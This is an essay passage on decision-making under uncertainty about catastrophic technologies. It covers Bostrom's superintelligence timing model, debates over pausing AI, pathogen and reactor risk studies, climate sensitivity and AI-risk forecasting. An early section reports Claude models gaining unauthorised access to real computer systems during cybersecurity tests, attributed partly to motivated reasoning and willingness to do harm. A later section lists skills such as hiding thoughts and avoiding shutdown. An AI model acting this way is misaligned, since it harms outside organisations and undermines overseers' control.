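David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change its course cheaply, but they know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing course is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the motor car. A British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the car's most serious problem would be the dust thrown up from untarred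 roads. By the time people recognised worse problems, whole cities depended on cars.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this dilemma. He recommended choosing technologies that people can easily correct if they discover a mistake. For example, a town can replace buses more easily than it can move an underground railway. This advice is of limited use when a first mistake could leave no chance to correct it. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving fears this about smarter-than-human AI, which he thinks has about a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. His 2026 essay in *TIME* is titled "We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late".

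### Tests that carry the risk they measure

Small-scale trials are the usual compromise between waiting and acting, but they work only if the danger stays inside the trial. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration that the testers didn't know about had connected the models to the open internet. The testers had also removed the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models, as is standard in such tests.

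Anthropic also took until August 2026 to identify an incident from January, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. That is reassuring about the past tests, but seven months would be far too long if a test had started something that people had to stop at once.

In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, and also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company learned something about its models that a better-sealed test might not have revealed,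 and it changed its practices.

A decision-maker should weigh the danger of a test against its value. In the running example, a study that found 99 per cent of flaws was worth about 0.99. If the study itself had more than about a 0.99-in-a-million chance of causing the catastrophe, she would do better to refuse the project without testing it.

### Bostrom's case for moving fast and then pausing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette that some opponents make. A patient with severe heart disease who goes without an operation has a small chance of dying on any given day, and these chances add up. The operation is much more likely to kill her than any single day of waiting, but she may live for many years if it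 succeeds. In the analogy, humanity is the patient, and the disease is ageing and everything else that now kills 170,000 people a day.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, and counts only the interests of people already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would bring rejuvenation medicine and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At about 0.07 per cent a year, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching gives a longer expected life when

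(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97 per cent.

The break-even probability of failure is as high as 97 per cent because the gain is much larger than the loss. Success adds 1,360 years to the average life, while failure takes away 40, and 1,360 / (1,360 + 40) is 97 per cent. In the running example, the loss was a million times the gain. Here the gain is larger because Bostrom treats refusing superintelligence as certain death at a later date. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even probability would be 33 per cent.

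Launching later may be safer. Bostrom therefore lets the chance of disaster fall steadily from its starting value *p*₀ as safety research advances. If *r* is the rate of progress, the chance after *t* years is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). Write *m*₀ for the present yearly death rate, 1/40, and *m*₁ for the rate after success, 1/1,400. Waiting longer makes the launch safer, but more people die before it. Expected life is longest if the launch happens at

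*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately if this is negative. Put another way, people should wait until the chance of disaster has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*). The formula gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk of 5% | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
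| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace. If it hardly falls, waiting adds too little safety to justify a long delay, and if it falls quickly, a short wait provides most of the safety available. In one case, people would wait 9.4 years and still launch with a 19 per cent chance that everyone dies.

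Some refinements lengthen the delay and others shorten it. Caring less about distant years favours waiting, because most of the benefit lies in the far future. Risk aversion also favours waiting. As Bostrom notes, few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once. A better quality of life after success usually favours launching sooner, and so does giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor, who have less to lose and less time to wait.

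Bostrom's recommendation to pause comes from a further model, in which the rate of safety progress changes over time. Until a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and very little after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or a few years once the system exists. In some, it is also best to speed up beforehand to reach the period of rapid progress sooner.

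He also adds safety tests, which a system with risk *r* fails with probability *r*. The decision-maker initially thinks the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent, which average 50 per cent. A single pass would lower the average to about 20 per cent, even before counting any improvement in the system. Such tests can separate terrible systems from fairly safe ones, but they can't reliably tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. With tests, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a date in advance.

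Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", although he says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The advice combines learning by doing, which produces the system, with learning by waiting before release. It assumes that an unreleased system would be safe to study and that the burst of progress would come quickly. Nobody has tested either assumption, and the cybersecurity tests give reason for caution about the first.

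Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects much slower progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He was replying to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable and believes that people can build AI safely. Lifland does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up their work. As with Gan's two promises, whether knowledge arrives in time depends on how productive safety research will be, and the only data so far come from weaker systems.

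### Objections to the surgery comparison

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the attitude behind Bostrom's paper abhorrent in the present circumstances. He objects first that it counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people to care about the far future. If future generations count, a delay of a few years loses a tiny part of what is at stake, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom himself cites his 2003 finding that, from this wider point of view, even very long delays can be best if they reduce the risk of extinction.

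Bostrom has told critics that he doesn't endorse the narrower view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful for philosophers to work out what each part implies. He adds that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Häggström is unimpressed, because Bostrom chose to publish this analysis now and leave the wider one for later. Bostrom's disclaimers are reasonable in philosophy, but they mean that the 97 per cent figure is no guide to what society should accept.

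Living people also want things besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, and many want humanity to continue. Bostrom expects their concern for one another to roughly cancel out, because people who want their children to live long would favour delay and people who want their ageing parents cured would favour speed. This leaves out concern for people not yet born. Häggström suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but Bostrom's models contain no evidence about what people would accept either.

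Critics also question the medical benefits. Doubt about whether superintelligence could stop ageing matters less than one might expect. If it had only a 10 per cent chance of extending life to 1,400 years, and life expectancy otherwise stayed at 40, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years and the limit would still be 77 per cent. The possibility of getting the same medicine without superintelligence matters more. If there were an even chance of getting it soon, life expectancy without a launch would average 720 years and the limit would fall to 49 per cent.

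Bostrom accepts that progress against ageing would justify a longer wait for superintelligence. If people became confident that ordinary medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks postponing superintelligence for 50 years might make sense. But he has also said that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far. His go/no-go calculation leaves out the possibility of a result worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI.

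The surgery comparison seems weakest on consent. A patient who chooses a dangerous operation risks her own life, but whoever launched superintelligence would also risk the lives of people who had refused. Bostrom's analysis shows that people's interests differ, because a healthy young person can wait much longer than someone who is dying. Häggström would require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. The disclaimer about policy offers some defence, but it doesn't explain how people should decide when they disagree.

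### Whether a paused technology could restart

Delay preserves a choice only if people can still take the other option afterwards. Among the many ways Bostrom says a pause could go wrong, a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban. In an earlier interview, which *Bostrom Goes Unheard* describes as mostly about the danger of extinction, he had already raised the possibility that people might never build such AI. In the 2026 paper he suggests how this could happen. People might reach the planned date, decide not to launch that day, and reason the same way each time, like a swimmer who keeps putting off a plunge into cold water.

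Writers on LessWrong disagreed in November 2026 about the risk that AI development, once paused, would not restart for an extremely long time. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) thought this risk was low. She compared people who worry about it to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. She argued that if the technology is as valuable as its supporters think, people are unlikely to forget about it. She also thought it odd for the present generation to make a huge sacrifice to keep its successors from making the decision.

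Three weeks later, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argued in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a period in which funding dries up. In wolajacy's view, progress in AI comes from the long-run improvement of computer chips and a rapid rise in investment. The investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, so it would be hard to revive, leaving only the slower improvement in chips. wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

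These two positions are largely compatible, because investors could lose interest for a decade without society giving up the technology forever. Funding for AI fell sharply in the 1970s and again around 1990, and it recovered both times. This history supports Grace on permanence, although neither downturn followed a deliberate ban. It also supports wolajacy on the difficulty of a quick restart. How much a long downturn would matter depends on the weight given to future generations. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, about 39 per cent of people now alive would die during a 20-year delay. Someone who gives future generations equal weight would still consider that delay a small loss.

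The chance of a permanent stop also matters less when the risk is high. In the running example with a loss of 1,000,000, going ahead at once is worth slightly less than never going ahead, so waiting is better however likely it is that the project never restarts. With a loss of 100,000, waiting is only slightly better even if the project is sure to restart, and she should go ahead now if the chance of a permanent stop is more than about 4 per cent. So only people who think the danger is great can reasonably dismiss the worry about restarting.

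Some proposals try to make a restart part of the plan. On 3 November, Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, described a pause in which one company stops its frontier training runs and resumes them if others do not follow. Its staff would move to safety research and products instead of losing their jobs, which would make restarting easier. He acknowledges that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was working, and that companies rarely act on such evidence. On a larger scale, Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Lifland's colleagues in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and keep the whole process reversible.

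People also disagree about what an early pause would teach, and no one has tried one yet. Bostrom worries that if a pause came too soon, people would conclude that it had been pointless and be less willing to pause when it mattered. *AI pause the case for ASAP* predicts the opposite, arguing that many people withhold support because they think a pause is impossible, so doing it once would show that it can be done and leave the machinery in place for the next time.

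The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants governments and companies to build the means to slow AI development before they know whether they will need it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) calls this "building the brakes". Having the means to slow down would not oblige anyone to do so. Carlsmith expects stopping to be simpler to arrange than restarting. An international body that only had to halt progress could watch for forbidden training runs, but one that also approved new systems would have to evaluate their safety, which it might be unable to do unless rival countries shared their algorithms.

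## Whether more study has settled such disputes before

Anyone who delays a dangerous step to learn more is predicting that research will produce an answer in time. Earlier disputes offer some evidence on how often it does. American officials commissioned large studies of pathogen research and nuclear reactors during disputes over both, and climate scientists have spent more than four decades trying to pin down how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. More recently, forecasters have tried to find out why they disagree about AI.

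### Pathogen research

In 2011 scientists in the Netherlands and the United States made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters of such gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new abilities, hoped to learn which wild strains to watch. Opponents feared that an altered virus would escape and start a pandemic. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for such experiments on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. In its minutes, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, or NSABB (2016), described the pause as time for the board and the government to consider the risks, benefits and need for new policy.

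Published estimates of the danger differed by a factor of at least three million. In December 2014 the public health researchers Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of a pandemic at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 for each year that a laboratory did the work. Ron Fouchier, who had led the Dutch experiment, replied in 2015 that his own laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby had started from past infections at American high-containment laboratories, whereas Fouchier factored in the specific safeguards at his own.

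The National Institutes of Health paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific about $1.1 million to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, and commissioned a separate ethical analysis. Gryphon took eight months and produced about a thousand pages. Casagrande (2016), who led the work, explained in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that his team estimated the risk from accidents, the risk from theft and misuse, and the benefits. Too little was known about how often laboratory workers make mistakes, and what happens when they do, to estimate how likely a pandemic was. The team instead estimated how much the risk changed when a laboratory worked with an altered pathogen rather than a wild one.

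This kind of comparison can't show whether a risk is above or below break-even. Suppose a study finds that altering a virus makes it ten times as dangerous to work with. If the original risk was one in a billion, the new one is one in 100 million, and the experiment in the running example is clearly worth doing. If the original risk was one in a million, the new one is one in 100,000, and the experiment is clearly not worth doing.

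Critics also had little time to check the work. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, complained that he had less than a month to comment before the board met. He covered only the chapter on accidents because he thought it nearly impossible for anyone to follow the whole analysis in that time. A year after the board had finished, two of Gryphon's own staff published an article whose title states their conclusion, *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk of Laboratory Accidents* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017).

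The study did help officials decide which experiments to worry about, because comparing experiments can answer that question. In May 2016 the board advised that only a small subset of gain-of-function experiments was risky enough to need extra oversight. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review of proposals for such work.

The disagreement grew fiercer when people began to argue over whether Covid-19 had come from a laboratory. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, more than ten years after the first pause, President Trump ordered another suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written a replacement policy. They missed their 120-day deadline.

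### Nuclear reactors

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate how likely a major reactor accident was. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the plan persuaded Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the commission, but that he asked whether they dared attempt it. Sixty people worked on the study for three years, and it cost about $4 million.

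The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance that a reactor core would melt at about one in 20,000 a year. American commercial reactors of the relevant types had by then run for only about 200 reactor-years, without a core melting. By the rule of three, that record showed only that the rate was below about one in 67 a year. The study's estimate was about 300 times lower than that limit, so it came almost entirely from the analysis. Rasmussen's team calculated it from the failure rates of parts, the same method used for the reactor estimate that Weinberg had questioned in 1972. They agreed with him that nobody could prove the list of possible accidents was complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one important enough to change the result significantly.

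Critics in Congress and elsewhere objected, and in 1977 the commission appointed a review group of seven under the physicist Harold Lewis. After a year, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, reported that they could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but were sure that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty. The team had given too little weight to single causes that disable several safety systems at once, which lowered the estimate. It had also given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which raised it.

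Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* took the industry's side and argued that the 1975 estimate was most likely 12 times too high, but also that its stated error range was 13 times too narrow. So the review of a $4 million study had led to agreement that the risk was poorly known, but not on how large it was.

In January 1979 the commission accepted the criticism. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), told Congress that the commission no longer regarded the figure for overall risk as reliable. The commission told its staff they could still use the method to compare designs and types of accident. Officials had to use Gryphon's results in much the same way almost 40 years later.

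The comparisons soon proved useful. Rasmussen's team had found that small coolant leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed a large part of the risk, and Lewis's group had complained that the commission paid too little attention to this finding. Ten weeks after the commission's statement, a routine disturbance at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to a small leak through a stuck valve. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. Rempe (2012), in *Revisiting insights from 3 mile island Unit 2*, reports that it took three years before video cameras revealed a large void in the upper core. The clean-up then became a research project on what some called a "large scale experiment".

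Accidents thus provided evidence that studies could not. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) compared the models' estimates of reactor core damage with the accident record. There had been three core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or five if the three cores damaged at Fukushima in 2011 are counted separately. A cautious reading of the models, a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year, implied about one. Sornette and colleagues called the difference worrying but warned that the numbers were too small to support broad conclusions.

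If core-damage accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. Counting Fukushima as one accident gives a total of three in about 15,000 reactor-years.

| True yearly rate per reactor | Accidents expected | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 19% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.75 | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.05% |

The record almost rules out one in 100,000 as an average for the world's reactors over that period. It casts some doubt on one in 20,000, although that estimate was for American designs and one of the accidents was at Chernobyl, a Soviet plant with a very different design. The record is quite consistent with one in 10,000.

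People still disagree about which accidents to count. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* lists ten core melts, many of them at early research reactors, or one per 1,900 reactor-years. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the industry's World Nuclear Association, counts three significant accidents at power plants in more than 20,000 reactor-years. The definition matters even more for large releases of radioactivity. The models implied an expected total of about 0.1 such releases by 2011. If Chernobyl and Fukushima both count, the chance of at least two releases under the models was only about one in 200. If only releases that happen before an effective evacuation count, Chernobyl may be the only one, and the chance of at least one was about one in ten.

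The Nuclear Regulatory Commission prefers its models to a worldwide average. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, object that the average treats all reactors as alike and ignores the changes engineers made after each accident. Fouchier made much the same objection about laboratories. Siu and colleagues have better evidence for it, because pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to check the models' inputs, and those inputs broadly agree with experience. The models' overall rate of core damage is harder to check, because one damaged core in about 3,840 American reactor-years is compatible with any rate from about one in 100,000 reactor-years to one in 1,250.

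Frequent small accidents can also give a misleading picture of rare large ones. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) compiled data on 174 nuclear accidents since 1946. Costly accidents became much less frequent per reactor, and the typical one did about 3.5 times less damage after Three Mile Island. But the largest accidents became more extreme compared with the rest, and Fukushima caused nearly 60 per cent of the total damage.

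Operators and regulators learned a great deal. After Three Mile Island they introduced realistic control-room simulators and new emergency instructions, and after Fukushima designers worked on removing heat for long periods without mains power. But governments still disagree about nuclear power. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 while other countries were building more. They disagree partly about waste, cost and trust, and a better estimate of core damage has little bearing on those issues.

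### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated it at between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave the same range in 1990. It raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 but returned it to 1.5°C in 2013, so 34 years of research had apparently not narrowed the range.

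The panel's latest full assessment, in 2021, finally narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C. Much of the progress came from a 2020 review by 25 scientists, led by Steven Sherwood, who spent about four years combining three kinds of evidence: studies of how clouds and other processes respond to warming, the temperature record since the nineteenth century, and signs of how cold or warm the Earth was in the distant past. Faster computers and more detailed models did not narrow the range. The newest models' estimates of sensitivity varied more than the previous generation's, from 1.8 to 5.6°C.

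None of these is precise by itself, but an error in one need not affect the others. Suppose three estimates each have a margin of error of 1.5°C. If their errors are independent, their average has a margin of 1.5 / √3, or about 0.87°C. If they all share the same error, the margin stays at 1.5°C however many are averaged. The review's answer depends on a judgment about how far its evidence was independent, and the review tested how much the answer changed under other assumptions.

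Scientists also agreed on what they were trying to measure. Whether they expected a high or low sensitivity, they could work out what each value implied for the last ice age and check that against the evidence. They still don't all agree on the value. In 2023 James Hansen and his co-authors argued for about 4.8°C, which is above the likely range.

Part of the evidence came from the harm itself, because the warming since 1979 made the temperature record more informative. Learning this way was tolerable only because the climate warms by a fraction of a degree per decade. Governments acted before the range narrowed. They agreed in 2010 to aim to keep warming below 2°C, and they strengthened that aim in Paris in 2015, two years after the range had widened again. The narrower range later made some very mild and very severe forecasts harder to defend, but it did little to settle who should cut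 emissions and how much they should pay.

### Forecasters who disagree about AI

No comparable body of evidence exists for catastrophe from AI, so researchers have studied the disagreement itself. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The rest were experts on particular dangers or catastrophic risk in general. Participants forecast alone, then in teams, and then exchanged arguments with other teams. They could win prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy.

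The superforecasters and AI experts persuaded one another of very little. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive method, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried participants were all experts in the field, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. For about eight weeks they read the same material, debated, and looked for questions whose answers would show by 2030 who was closer to the truth.

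| Group | Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The researchers found little sign that the two groups had misunderstood each other. The groups had fairly similar expectations for the years up to 2030, but they disagreed about the more distant future and about how much to trust a long theoretical argument that conflicts with ordinary experience.

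The researchers looked for useful questions by applying the value of information to beliefs instead of choices. In an example from *adversarial collab*, the institute's published code, a forecaster called Eve puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3 per cent. She thinks a cyberattack might kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030, but she would still say 3 per cent if it did, so the question has no value to her as a test.

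One of the best questions the participants found was whether independent evaluators would show by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point. If every such finding closed 5 per cent of the remaining gap, it would take 14 to halve it. The researchers studied only 22 people and chose them because they disagreed, so the result may exaggerate how stubborn people in general are.

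The groups were much closer in their estimates for the next 1,000 years. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) noted that the sceptics saw a real chance of disaster in that period. Their median estimate for extinction or some other severe and lasting harm was 30 per cent, against 40 per cent among the worried. Some of the dispute is therefore about when dangerous AI will arrive, which could become clear as the years pass.

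*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) presented the collaboration in a scientific journal. The same year, the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster had given a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median expert had given 8.6 per cent. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. Across all topics, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters did not hold noticeably different views about long-term risk, so three years of results had not shown whose view of catastrophe to trust.

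### Irving's argument

Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute after working at OpenAI and DeepMind, expects this to continue. In his October 2026 essay in *TIME*, he argued that people will not resolve the most basic disagreements about AI until it is too late to change course. He puts the chance that everyone dies at 50 per cent, which he offers as a sign of how many fundamental questions remain open rather than as a precise estimate. He thinks that people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome.

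He tried to show that the danger needs no exotic assumptions. According to *TIME Essay Warns of 50% Chance Superintelligent AI Kills Humanity* (2026), a news summary of the essay, he listed four skills that would be enough for an AI system to kill everyone: hacking computers, persuading people, hiding its thoughts, and coordinating many copies or agents. He thinks these are very close to abilities that companies already train for. He concludes that governments should pause development now, and that difficult theoretical disputes should not delay urgent decisions.

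The adversarial collaboration supports Irving's prediction that people will go on disagreeing, but continued disagreement does not by itself justify a pause. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12 per cent faces the same unresolved questions. Irving's conclusion also depends on the downsides of a pause and how much danger it would remove.

Suppose someone had to make a single choice about whether to proceed with an AI project, and the two groups' final estimates were the chances of catastrophe if it went ahead. Under the break-even formula, both groups would proceed if the loss were less than 4 times the gain, and both would refuse if it were more than about 830 times the gain. Their dispute over the probability would change the decision only between those limits. Real choices about AI are not this simple, since a pause would remove only part of the risk. But people who agree that extinction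 would be thousands of times worse than a delay may have less need to settle the probability than their arguments suggest.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) responded to the same uncertainty by asking for more people to study the problem. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried to be. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, admits that a treaty to slow AI would probably do more in the short term than better theory. Gowers still thinks the theory is worthwhile because cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

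### Evidence from deployed systems

Others think that useful evidence is already accumulating. Koh and Sanguanmoo made this point about the 2023 call for a pause, and Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, argues that it holds whether the danger is large or small. Researchers can test how models behave, study the calculations inside them and collect reports of incidents. This work is how people would notice a high risk in time to react, or might begin to find out that the risk is low. Henry thinks the odds should affect how much people spend on this work but not whether they do it.

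AI is easier to study than colliders or pathogen research in one respect, because companies run their models hundreds of millions of times and can search the records for smaller failures, as Anthropic did after its models broke into real computer systems. A developer can estimate how often a model exceeds its instructions, change the training and measure again. Evidence can therefore now inform disputes about whether current models ever deceive people or evade controls, which were once purely theoretical.

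The evidence reveals danger better than it establishes safety. Henry quotes Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind. Nanda is optimistic about using such methods to show that a model has harmful aims, but says that failing to find any "tells us little". *Flying blind into the AI age*, by the Oxford researchers Osborne and Barez (2026), calls for better tools to measure the safety of advanced systems.

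Smaller failures also help only if the large one would resemble them. Reactor engineers understood the physics of how a stuck valve could lead to a melted core, yet the typical accident became milder while the worst ones became more extreme. Researchers have no equally reliable account of how today's failures relate to what a much more capable system would do, so a worried observer can treat an incident as a warning while a sceptic treats it as a fault that was found and repaired.

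### Small failures, agreed tests and time

Study made the most progress where small failures were common and people recorded them. Nuclear engineers could learn from thousands of failed pumps and valves. Laboratory infections could have provided similar evidence in the pathogen dispute, but laboratories recorded their mistakes too poorly for Gryphon to estimate how often accidents happen. A reporting system for laboratory accidents might therefore have done more to narrow the disagreement between Lipsitch and Fouchier than another thousand-page analysis.

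Disputes also narrowed when the parties agreed beforehand on what evidence would count against their views. Climate scientists could do this because each value of climate sensitivity implied something about past temperatures. The adversarial collaborators tried to do the same for AI, but found that answers to the best questions they could resolve by 2030 would hardly change their views. A better test could change that. Advocates and opponents of a pause could each publish, before anyone ran it, which results would change their minds and by how much.

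Even with good data and a shared question, progress was slow. Climate scientists took 42 years to halve the likely range of one physical quantity. It took about 50 years of operating reactors around the world to rule out the most optimistic estimates of core damage, and people survived each accident to study it. If Irving is right that the outcome for AI depends on the next two to ten years, research would have to go much faster than it did in either case. AI may speed up that research, but it may also speed up the development of the systems under study.

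## Whether tiny probabilities of vast losses should decide

Even successful research may not settle a decision if the possible loss is large enough. Good studies might show that the risk in the running example is below the break-even level of about one in a million. But if the loss were ten million times larger, as Kent estimated it would be once future generations are counted, the break-even level would fall to one in ten trillion. An undetectable flaw that left a risk of one in ten million would then make going ahead worth about −1,000,000. Even if that risk were a thousand times smaller, going ahead would be worth about −1,000, and the choice depends on a number that nobody has measured.

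Ord and colleagues counted only living people when they calculated the highest acceptable risk from the Large Hadron Collider, although they thought the loss of future generations might matter more. Kent's multiplier would lower their limit from about 1.5 in ten million to 1.5 in 100 trillion.

If there is no limit on how much a loss can count, no amount of study can justify going ahead. Every study leaves some chance of error, and a critic can always describe a loss large enough to outweigh the gain, even at that probability.

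### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman found a similar problem in the economics of climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asked how much people should give up now to protect consumption about two centuries from now.

Let *C* be future consumption after climate damage, with today's level set at 1. Economists usually assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. In the standard formula, its value is *C*^(−*η*), where *η* measures aversion to risk. If *η* is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. If *Y* is ln *C*, this value equals e^(−*ηY*), and an economist needs its average over all possible futures.

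Suppose *Y* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *s*. If the economist knows both, the average is finite:

E[e^(−*ηY*)] = e^(−*ημ* + *η*²*s*²/2).

But nobody knows *s*, the spread of the possible outcomes, so the economist has to estimate it from a limited number of observations and average over all the values that remain possible. This produces Student's *t*, a curve that looks much like the bell curve in the middle but has "fat" tails. Far from the centre, its probabilities fall only as a power of the distance, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially as consumption collapses. The value eventually grows faster than the probabilities shrink, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite.

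For example, suppose the probability density in the tail falls as the tenth power of *Y*. Going from *Y* = −20 to *Y* = −21 lowers the density by 39 per cent but makes an extra unit 7.4 times as valuable, so the product of density and value becomes about 4.5 times as large. With a bell curve whose standard deviation is 1, the same step would divide the density by about 800 million. More observations make the fat tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough to keep the product from eventually growing.

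At *Y* = −20, consumption is about two billionths of today's level, too little for anyone to live on. Weitzman therefore added a minimum level of consumption, below which society dies. He derived it from *λ*, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower chance of its own end. His "dismal theorem" shows that as *λ* increases, the value of an extra unit of future consumption grows without limit, no matter how much data people have.

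With *η* = 2, Weitzman's equations imply that society should give up a share *pλ* / (1 + *pλ*) of its consumption to remove a catastrophe of probability *p*, so the choice of *λ* has a large effect on that share.

| Value of *λ* | Share given up to remove a 0.5% chance | Share given up to remove a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.98% | 50% |

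Weitzman considered 100 a rough value for one person's life and presumed the value for civilisation was much higher, though nobody knows how much higher.

He also estimated, from 22 studies and an allowance for gases released by thawing soils, that the chance of eventual warming above 10°C was about 5 per cent, and above 20°C about 1 per cent. He called these figures "wildly uncertain". They look high against the narrower range for climate sensitivity that scientists adopted in 2021, but the theorem does not depend on them.

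### What the critics showed

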